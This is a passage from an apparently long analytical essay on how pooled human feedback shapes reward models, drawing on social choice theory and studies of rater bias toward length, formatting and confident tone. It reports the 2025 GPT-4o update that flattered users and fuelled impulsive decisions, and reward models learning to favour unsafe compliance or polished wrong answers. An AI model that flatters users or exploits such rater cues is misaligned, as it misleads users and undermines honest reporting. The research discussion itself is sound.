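| Both | Ten levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

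The standard pooled model falls between the two single-purpose models, as expected of a compromise between two groups of voters. Predicting a spread of scores alone made the results slightly worse. The improvement came from the cautious versions, which rate each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores. A harmful but useful answer has a high average and a wide spread, because it scores well on one standard and badly on the other, so its worst-case score is low.

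The models also produced a measure of hidden context, the share of variation in scores that the responses explain. In the mean-and-spread version it was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The ten-level version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower value for the combined labels, but their values differ so much that a single one would be hard to interpret without a comparison.

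In the original data, the harmlessness half consisted mostly of provocations and the helpfulness half of innocent requests, so a pooled model could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, though GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time when it used the same standard as they did. The experiment therefore shows what pooling does when the prompt doesn't reveal the standard, and real datasets may contain more clues. The cautious rule is also a choice of values, since it gives something close to a veto to whichever standard scores a response lowest. That is attractive for harmful answers, but it would also penalise a joke that a minority of raters dislikes.

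### What real raters disagree about

The vote view needs evidence that people who rate ordinary chatbot responses want different things. The most direct evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the individual labels behind two public datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from those scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless no rater had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

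To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
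| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity, or how much expertise the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors, including invented facts | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Researchers have often found that raters favour longer responses on average, but here individuals disagreed about how much detail they wanted. In one MultiPref pair, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error, and that over 75% involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified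 prompt.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The share of diverging pairs doesn't rule out random error, because with four raters a single slip breaks unanimity. If all four preferred the same response but each slipped independently 12% of the time, about 40% of pairs would show a disagreement. Pairs with strong preferences in both directions are harder to explain this way. The researchers also inferred the causes from reading the responses. Two answers that differ greatly in length may have divided raters for some other reason, and an error that the researchers missed wouldn't appear in the table. The researchers agreed moderately with one another on the causes (0.59 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). As Saravanan and colleagues' work implies, only repeated labels from the same raters could show how much of the disagreement lasts.

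The study's findings about reward models don't depend on why raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs of responses. A model that had learned that raters were split on a pair should give both responses similar scores, but the models scored them nearly as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. One model trained to predict aggregated HelpSteer2 scores separated the responses by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed, 1.34 points where they strongly disagreed and 0.86 points where most called it a tie. Training on every individual label instead of the aggregated ones made the models less confident overall but didn't help them distinguish split pairs from agreed ones.

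The researchers measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more contested than a random agreed pair. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The Bradley–Terry scores for a single 50–50 pair should converge to a tie, but a reward model has to generalise from other pairs. If long answers usually win, it will give a high score to the long answer in a new pair, and that single number can't also record that raters tend to split over length.

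Zhang and colleagues' remedy builds on distributional preference learning. Their reward model also predicts a mean and a spread, but it learns from ties and from the difference between slight and strong preferences, and it accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar responses similarly. On MultiPref it raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.62 and predicted individual choices as accurately as a standard model (66%). The original method of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 0.55, with an accuracy of only 53%. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the distribution of the five scores did best, at 0.65 against 0.49 for a standard model, though it was about two percentage points less accurate. These are real gains, but a model with an AUROC of 0.62 still gets more than a third of such comparisons wrong. The method also leaves open what a developer should do with a contested pair once the model has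 found it.

Automated rankings have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge the MultiPref responses, and it picked a winner in 74% of the pairs on which raters disagreed and 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. Where raters were divided over whether the chatbot should have refused, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of pairs and the refusal in 18%. A developer who chose a cautious policy would lose points on such a benchmark, even though many people would have supported the choice.

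### What social choice theory adds

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers treated reward learning as an election, tested it against the standard requirements for voting rules, and found several failures.

The dependence on C in the example above is a general weakness of the Borda count. Adding near-copies of C would increase B's lead, because B would beat each copy unanimously. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce such copies, since they tend to phrase the same answer in many slightly different ways. The learned scores can then depend on how often each kind of answer was sampled. A proposed correction gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to define "close". *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related point about majority cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer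 C to A. The ranking a reward model learns then depends on which comparisons are in the dataset.

If every rater prefers one response to another, any standard voting rule, including the Borda count, will rank the preferred response higher. Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with Bradley–Terry may score that response lower. Their theorem applies to models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features, so that every score depends on the same few weights.

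Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use an example with a single voter to explain how this can happen. If we call the two features polish and accuracy, the voter gives polish a weight of 0.1 and accuracy a weight of 1. The first response scores 1 for polish and 0 for accuracy, the second scores 0 for both, and the third scores −0.01 for polish and 0.01 for accuracy. The voter prefers the third to the second, because the gain in accuracy matters more than the loss of polish. But two of the three comparisons involve the first response, which differs from the others almost entirely in polish. If the size of the model's weights is limited, training puts nearly all of the available weight on polish, and the model ranks the second response above the third. Features that vary a lot in the data take weight away from features that vary little,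 even when the voter cares more about the latter.

Ordinary training doesn't limit the weights so strictly, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that disagreement between voters has a similar effect because it penalises large score differences. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, which is close to having raters who each judge a different feature. A response can then be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still receive a higher reward. More flexible reward models don't remove the problem, at least when they are polynomials of any fixed degree or small neural networks with one hidden layer and limited parameters. Better data might remove it, since Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum models respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly.

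These theorems show that failures are possible, not that they are common. Their examples are constructed to produce failures, and large reward models adjust their features during training instead of keeping them fixed. However, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does respect majority preferences if a single rater labels each comparison. Many datasets are labelled this way, although one label per pair is weak evidence of what most people would choose.

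Other researchers have studied how much worse off raters are as a result. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that standard training in effect constructs a "mythical" representative user and tries to please them. It defines distortion as the average utility of the best possible chatbot divided by that of the trained one. Halpern and colleagues summarise the worst case in terms of η, which measures how reliably raters pick the response they value more. When η is large, the distortion of standard training is at least about η and could grow as fast as η². No method that uses one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee distortion below about η/2.

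Nash learning from human feedback achieves that limit. It uses no reward model and searches for the chatbot with the highest win rate against its toughest possible opponent. On a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the result is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for giving each response that no other set beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for this rule with an example in which three out of five people rank blue first but the Borda count picks red. In the 60–40 example above, however, a maximal lottery would always give A, even though 40% of raters rank it last and nobody ranks B last. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes instead that outcomes should be proportional to the population, which here would mean giving each group its favourite response roughly in proportion to the group's size.

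No amount of data can settle which of these rules is right. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options in which the Borda count picks C, instant-runoff voting picks A and ranked pairs picks B. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it makes one voter a dictator. Developers can still choose a rule deliberately by choosing the training loss, and *Differential Voting* (2026) provides losses that correspond to other rules, including Copeland's. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, list as unsolved the question of who should choose the rule and how others could contest that choice.

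The comparison with elections has limits too. Dai and Fleisig note that voters all see the same short list of candidates, while each rater sees a different, tiny sample of endless possible responses. The raters may also not represent the people who will use the chatbot. And an election only has to pick a winner, but a reward model has to score responses that no rater has judged.

### Voting on taste and voting on facts

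Voting seems a reasonable way to decide how long answers should be, but a poor way to decide how much paracetamol is safe. The Borda theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because it describes only what pooling computes, not whether the result is legitimate.

People sometimes have good reason to vote on facts. Conitzer and colleagues refer to research on "epistemic democracy", the use of votes to settle factual questions, and suggest that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. But such a vote is an estimate, and it works only under the conditions that the noise view requires. A vote on the paracetamol dose doesn't meet them, because most people don't know the limit and will trust a confident answer. Voting also makes poor use of diversity, since a doctor who notices what everyone else missed still has only one vote.

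Pooled scores seem to follow opinion more closely when a question has one right answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate, for 150 pairs of responses, how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A widely used reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The sample was small, with only 44 single-answer prompts. The study also measured agreement with expected opinion rather than truth, so a mistake that the reward model shared with most people would have counted in its favour.

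A vote is easier to defend on matters of taste, but it still needs the right voters. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot's customers outvoted the students who needed the information most. Not every difference in taste requires a collective decision, either. A chatbot can give two users answers of different lengths if the developer can find out what each of them wants.

A pooled reward model can't apply one rule to taste and another to facts, because the labels don't record which one a rater was judging. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, verbosity and errors were both common causes of disagreement, and one pair could involve both. If 30% of raters reject one answer because they find it too long, and 30% reject another because they spot a dangerous dose, both answers lose the same share of votes.

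## The view that pooling rewards what every rater can see

Almost any rater can see that an answer is long or untidy, but few will notice a wrong dose. On the third view of pooling, the merged score can therefore favour polish even if every rater wants accurate answers.

Suppose every rater gives polish a weight of 1. One rater in five also checks accuracy and gives it a weight of 5, while the other four never check it and so give it a weight of 0. Both features then have an average weight of 1, but under the Bradley–Terry formula the votes don't split evenly between a polished wrong answer and a plain correct one. The table shows how often raters choose the first response in each pair.

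| Pair | Raters who check (20%) | Raters who don't (80%) | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished against plain, equally accurate | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Correct against wrong, equally polished | 99% | 50% | 60% |
| Polished and wrong against plain and correct | 2% | 73% | 59% |

The polished wrong answer wins about 59% of the time. Having the checkers care more about accuracy wouldn't help, because they already choose the correct answer almost every time. Accuracy alone can win at most 60% of the votes, which is all of the checkers' votes and half of everyone else's. If a share s of raters notice a feature, it can win at most (1 + s)/2 of the votes, so the largest score difference it can produce is ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)). With s = 0.2 that is 0.41, compared with 1.00 for polish. At least 46% of raters would have to check accuracy for it to count as much as polish.

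Under the noise view, average weights predicted the majority's choice because the weights followed a bell curve. Here the weights are lopsided, with most raters at zero and a few far above the average. Adding raters makes the problem worse. If a developer takes the majority label of eleven randomly chosen raters, the polished wrong answer wins 73% of the time, compared with 59% for a single rater.

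If every rater checked the answers and cared about accuracy as much as the checkers do, 98% would choose the correct one. The 80% who don't check aren't rejecting accuracy, because they don't know that the answers differ in accuracy.

A reward model that has learned these values from pairs differing in one feature adds 1.00 for polish and subtracts 0.40 for an error. Making a plain correct answer polished but wrong therefore raises its score by 0.60, and reinforcement learning then encourages that change.

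### Confident wording and missed errors

The figure of one rater in five is invented, but an experiment found something close to it. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected several language models' responses to how-to questions and to requests for news summaries and product descriptions. One group of paid online raters marked whether each response contained any of ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

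The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about which answers were refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which contained factual errors (0.64). Both results fit the third view, because anyone can see a refusal but finding a factual error takes work. They could also mean that raters mind refusals more.

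The second experiment changed the tone of the answers. The researchers added one of four instructions to the model's prompt, and the raters saw only the resulting answer. Two instructions varied assertiveness, asking the model to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive. The other two varied complexity, asking for either short words suitable for a child or the technical language of an expert. Including a baseline with no added instruction, the experiment produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of raters judged overall quality, errors, and how assertive and complex each answer seemed.

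A change of tone might also change the number of real mistakes. To allow for this, the three researchers checked a subset of 300 answers and used their findings as the "expert" standard. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals. The last column divides the crowd's figure by the experts', which gives roughly the largest share of errors that the crowd can have caught.

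| Instruction to the model | Crowd | Researchers | Share caught, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

When the model sounded assertive, the crowd reported half as many factual errors as in the baseline, although the researchers found slightly more. Complexity made little difference to the crowd's figures. The pattern was similar for misrepresenting the request, which the crowd found in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers found in 19.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%.

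These raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical rater probably spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error. Raters who choose between chatbot responses in ordinary use have no instructions to check anything.

The researchers knew their own hypothesis, which weakens the comparison. The 300 answers were also spread over five conditions, with about 60 in each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large to be chance. It's hard to say how much of the change with tone comes from raters' trust in confident language, because cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Raters may also mark an error in an answer that sounds unsure without having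 found one.

Answers that raters perceived as more assertive also scored higher for overall quality (correlation 0.68), as did more complex answers (0.53). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since raters may perceive a good answer as a confident one.

The paper's evidence on training is weaker. Hosking and colleagues compared existing models instead of training one on the ratings. The main two were Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive, as one would expect if RLHF raised assertiveness more than quality. But the two models also differed in size, training data and developer, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The comparison does show that a model can reach similar quality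 scores with less assertive answers, as Command did.

### Longer answers

Length is the most familiar case. In 2024 some users of Arena wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. The group that then ran the site investigated in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), and its method has become the standard way to adjust rankings for style. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

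P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(A) − β(B) + γ·z)))

Here β is the strength of each chatbot, z is the difference in style between the two responses, and γ is the weight on style. The calculation estimates β and γ together from the votes. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then put on a standard scale. Dividing by the sum makes 40 tokens (words or parts of words) against 20 a large difference (0.33) and 520 against 500 a tiny one (0.02).

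The weight on length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent. The weights on lists, headings and bold text were all below 0.04 once the formula included length. After adjustment for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The preference for longer responses persists in more recent data. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, built from comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations in the company's chat application. A response 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with some of the remaining comparisons ending in ties. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

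Users of the application also tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users unconsciously take the delay as a sign of careful thought. Slower models may also be better in ways the formula doesn't account for.

Length matters less once an answer is long. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. An advantage of one standard deviation in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers, but by 6.3% among longer ones. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues similarly found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers began to repeat themselves. People don't seem to want ever longer answers, which fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that raters often disagree about how much detail is right.

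A reward model can turn this moderate preference into a general rule. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tried to separate what a reward model applies to new responses from what it only remembers. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM and of Community Alignment, another public dataset. Each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. If the model predicts a pair correctly whether or not it trained on that pair, it has learned a rule that covers the pair, but if it succeeds only after training on the pair, it has memorised the pair as an exception.

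The rule usually covered pairs in which raters preferred the longer or more complex response. The model had to memorise pairs in which they preferred the shorter one, and in PRISM the preferred responses in the most memorised pairs were very brief, some only a single word. Similarly, the model predicted that raters would prefer an answer that did what they asked, and it memorised the pairs in which they preferred a refusal.

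Labels from raters who notice what others miss may change the scores of the responses they judged without changing how the model scores new ones. However, Verhoeven and colleagues didn't test factual errors, and they estimated each pair's score on unseen data from only five runs. A check with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions. Their review of earlier work cites several studies in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features, and the chatbots trained with it lost little performance. Developers can also correct for length inside a reward model, but they have to decide how much of the preference for length to remove.

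### Formatting and tone

Raters can see bold text and headings before reading the response. In the French votes, bold text had the strongest link with winning of any formatting feature. On its own, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 27.0% higher odds of winning. That figure fell to 19.0% when Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11.0% when they also controlled for length and language. In an otherwise even contest, 11.0% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time.

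The estimate shrinks because these features occur together. Long answers have more headings, and answers with headings have more bold text, so a calculation that includes only one of these features attributes the effects of all three to that one. Differences between chatbots explain much of the rest of the drop. Without an adjustment for which chatbot wrote each answer, the final figure for bold text would be 29.1% instead of 11.0%.

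A small advantage can still change a chatbot's ranking a lot if it appears in nearly every answer. With the full adjustment for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and one Mistral model from second to 28th.

If bold text wins votes because it is easy to see, its advantage should be smaller when raters have more information. Zilinskas and colleagues compared votes cast after one exchange with votes cast after a longer conversation. In the full analysis, the advantage of bold text was 15.8% after one exchange and 3.1% after several. The advantage of a varied vocabulary, which a rater can notice only by reading, fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This is what the third view predicts, but users choose whether to continue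 a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

Vocabulary also shows the limits of this view. It is far less conspicuous than bold text, but its link with winning across all votes (16.8%) was stronger. A feature can influence votes without being visible at a glance, as long as most people who read the answer respond to it. Readers can respond to lively prose, but they usually can't tell whether a dose is correct if they have never looked it up.

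Tone has a similar effect. Arena extended its adjustment to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to sort responses by tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

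According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and found two new biases in those votes. Users favoured the response on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The site now corrects for these biases too. Neither has anything to do with quality, so these corrections are easier to justify than the one for length.

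### Agreement with the user

Users can tell at once whether a chatbot agrees with them, but they may find out only later, or never, whether the agreement was good for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

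OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

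OpenAI's checks before release had the same problem. The new model did well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none had identified flattery as the reason, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company released the model because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. As in the paracetamol example, everyone else's favourable reactions outweighed what a few people with relevant experience had noticed.

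The case supports the third view less directly than the experiment on assertiveness does. Several changes went into the update together, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. Raters also miss the problem for a different reason. With more time, a rater could look up a dose and find that it's wrong, but no amount of time spent on a single reply would show what months of flattery will do to a person. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

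### Searching for features nobody suspected

All these studies began with a feature chosen in advance. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that finds the features first and then examines preferences.

The researchers first convert both responses in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and style, and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, about four of which are active in any one pair. At this stage a feature is just a number, so a language model reads five pairs in which that number is large and describes what distinguishes the two responses, for example "uses emojis". A second language model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if this model's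 judgements match the original numbers better than chance. Finally, they measure how well each feature predicts the raters' choices while holding the difference in length constant.

The method distinguishes what a dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. If both responses in every pair have the same tone, the labels can't show which tone raters prefer. PRISM's responses come from 21 models and vary mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, with instructions to reflect diverse values, and these vary more in content.

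Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: Arena votes, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the preference data for the Tulu 3 model. The table lists some of the larger effects.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
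| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement, not guidance | +10 | 18% |

The change in win rate is the difference between how often a response wins when it has the feature and how often it wins when its rival has it. For formatting, +19 points therefore means that the formatted response wins about 60% of the time. A refusal wins about 35% of the time. A feature that only a fifth of raters notice cannot move this measure by more than 20 points. So if refusals themselves cause the 31-point gap, at least three in ten votes must depend on them.

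On Arena, these few simple features predicted votes almost as well as a fine-tuned reward model with three billion parameters. They scored 0.700 and the reward model scored 0.716, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HH-RLHF the gap was much larger, 0.587 against 0.789, so a reward model trained on that dataset learns a good deal that these features don't capture.

Refusals are a poor example of a feature that raters overlook. Arena users saw that one chatbot had refused and the other had complied, and they preferred the one that complied, often when the request was for sexual or otherwise harmful material. They seem to have voted that way because they wanted what they had asked for. Any harm from complying falls on others or comes later, as it does with flattery.

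The researchers also found that some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on Arena but was the most disliked of the compared features in PRISM. Readers on Reddit liked a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment disliked it. All of these features are easy to see, so visibility can explain why a feature has a large weight, but not whether raters will like it. If a developer mixes the datasets, which come from people who were doing different things, opposite preferences may cancel out.

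A reward model may also overgeneralize a preference that makes sense in context. Raters in Community Alignment strongly disliked responses about sustainability, although three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. In one example, someone asked for an elegant outfit, and a response recommended renting clothes to protect the environment. A reward model could learn to give lower scores to responses about sustainability in general, including answers to people who had asked about it.

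Community Alignment records who gave each label, so the researchers could estimate how much individual raters differ. Raters differed most over prose paragraphs versus bulleted lists. They disliked paragraphs on average, with a mean weight of −0.37, but the standard deviation across raters was 0.42, nearly twice that of the next feature. From this spread, the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. Pooling ignores these raters for a different reason than it ignores raters who check facts, since everyone can see the bullet points and most people like them.

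Movva and colleagues then tested whether the feature for refusals shapes what a reward model learns. They took the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, in which one response refused and the other usually gave unsafe material, and swapped the labels so that the refusal counted as the winner. They trained reward models on the original and the altered data and tested both on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model must pick the best of several responses. On the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The model trained on data with 1,000 swapped labels scored 46.2%, and performance in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't measurably change.

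The researchers changed only the labels, so this is much better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. A small set of labels had caused the reward model to penalise refusals. The test doesn't show that the users were mistaken, though, and the swap replaced their judgement with the researchers'. The same 1,000 changes also shifted the Arena ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points.

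*What's In My Human Feedback?* can't show how much raters reward accuracy compared with formatting, which is where the third view most needs evidence. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Even with those questions included, their method might have missed accuracy. Changing "eight tablets" to "twelve" makes the paracetamol answer unsafe but would probably barely change its embedding.

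### When length and structure are signs of quality

Raters may prefer a long answer because it is better. An explanation that works through a problem step by step is longer than a bare result and more likely to be right, as LMSYS acknowledges. Headings can help readers find what matters. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people learn from teaching materials. If raters like structure because it makes an answer easier to use, adjusting for style removes credit for part of what made the answer good.

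The French data give this reply some support. Chatbots that format more also tend to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60), though the ratings come from the same votes. If formatting only misled voters, removing its influence should have brought the ranking closer to other measures of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven capability benchmarks, and the formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less than the original with all seven. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correlation was 0.717 for the original ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. None of the differences between the original and formatting-adjusted rankings was statistically clear, and the comparison covered only 10 to 38 models per benchmark. This weak evidence does not support the common assumption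 that an adjusted ranking is more accurate.

In the lens model, length, structure and confidence are cues that can each track the quality raters can't see more or less closely. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, complex language was a slightly useful cue, because complex answers had fewer factual errors (18.6%) than simple ones (25.0%). Assertiveness was misleading, with errors in 24.6% of assertive answers and 12.5% of cautious ones. These figures come from small samples and from models told to adopt a tone, so they may not hold for answers in general. But they suggest that it makes little sense to treat all style as bias, or all of it as quality.

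A cue that is valid when raters see it can also stop being valid during training. Suppose longer answers are more accurate at first, because models with more knowledge write more. A reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and reinforcement learning then rewards the language model for every extra paragraph. Padding is easier to add than knowledge, so length grows faster than accuracy and stops being a sign of it. The thumbs-down button in ChatGPT may similarly have become a less useful signal once training relied on it more. Therefore, even if raters were right to trust a cue in the original data, it may not be safe for a reward model to reward it.

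Most of the evidence on length and formatting can't separate bias from quality, because it comes from votes on answers that differ in many ways at once. Controlling for more features doesn't solve this, because correctness is rarely one of them. LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both call for experiments that randomly vary the presentation. An arena could show the same answer to some users with headings and bold text and to others as plain paragraphs, without changing any words. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. Ai and colleagues used this design in their advertising study, changing only the position of the advertisement. Length is harder to test this way because it's difficult to lengthen an answer without adding content, though researchers could add sentences that repeat what the answer already says.

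A clean experiment on formatting would only show that formatting wins votes, and a supporter of pooling could reply that readers are entitled to like it. To show that formatting or tone hides errors, researchers have to control the errors as well. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate answers with deliberate flaws, and they report a worrying bias in the ratings of answers with factual errors. A fuller experiment would include correct and incorrect versions of each answer, both in plain and polished form. If polish reduced the penalty for an error, it would be hiding the error, but if it raised the ratings of correct and incorrect answers equally, raters would simply be enjoying the polish.

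In another design, the researcher shows raters the correct dose after they have chosen and asks them to choose again. Those who switch had missed the error or believed it, and those who don't had other priorities. In a related study by Hosking and colleagues, raters who checked answers for errors also gave overall scores. These scores matched the errors more closely than those of raters who had never seen the error list. Drawing raters' attention to errors seems to have made them weigh errors more heavily. But these raters had just marked the errors themselves, so some may only have been making their scores consistent with their marks.

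## The view that each attribute should be scored separately

If checking for errors makes raters weigh errors more heavily, a developer might ask them to score attributes such as correctness, safety and clarity separately, instead of asking for an overall preference. The developer would then combine the scores using published weights.

Dawes's biopsy example supports separate scoring, because the features the doctors recorded predicted survival but their overall ratings didn't. Raters could also divide the work. For the paracetamol answers, the doctor could score the dose, the safety reviewer the warnings, and the layperson how easy each answer is to follow. People could also challenge the weight given to each score, whereas under pooling the relative value of accuracy and polish depends partly on who rated which pairs, and nobody has to justify it.

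### From one preference to five scores

Researchers first split quality into attributes for particular tasks. A 2020 study of summaries distinguished accuracy, coverage and coherence, and a 2023 study by Wu and colleagues distinguished relevance, factuality and completeness in long answers. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which cites both studies, extended this approach to chatbot responses in general with a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. The paper warns that ordinary preference data don't record why one response is better, so a reward model may simply learn to prefer longer responses.

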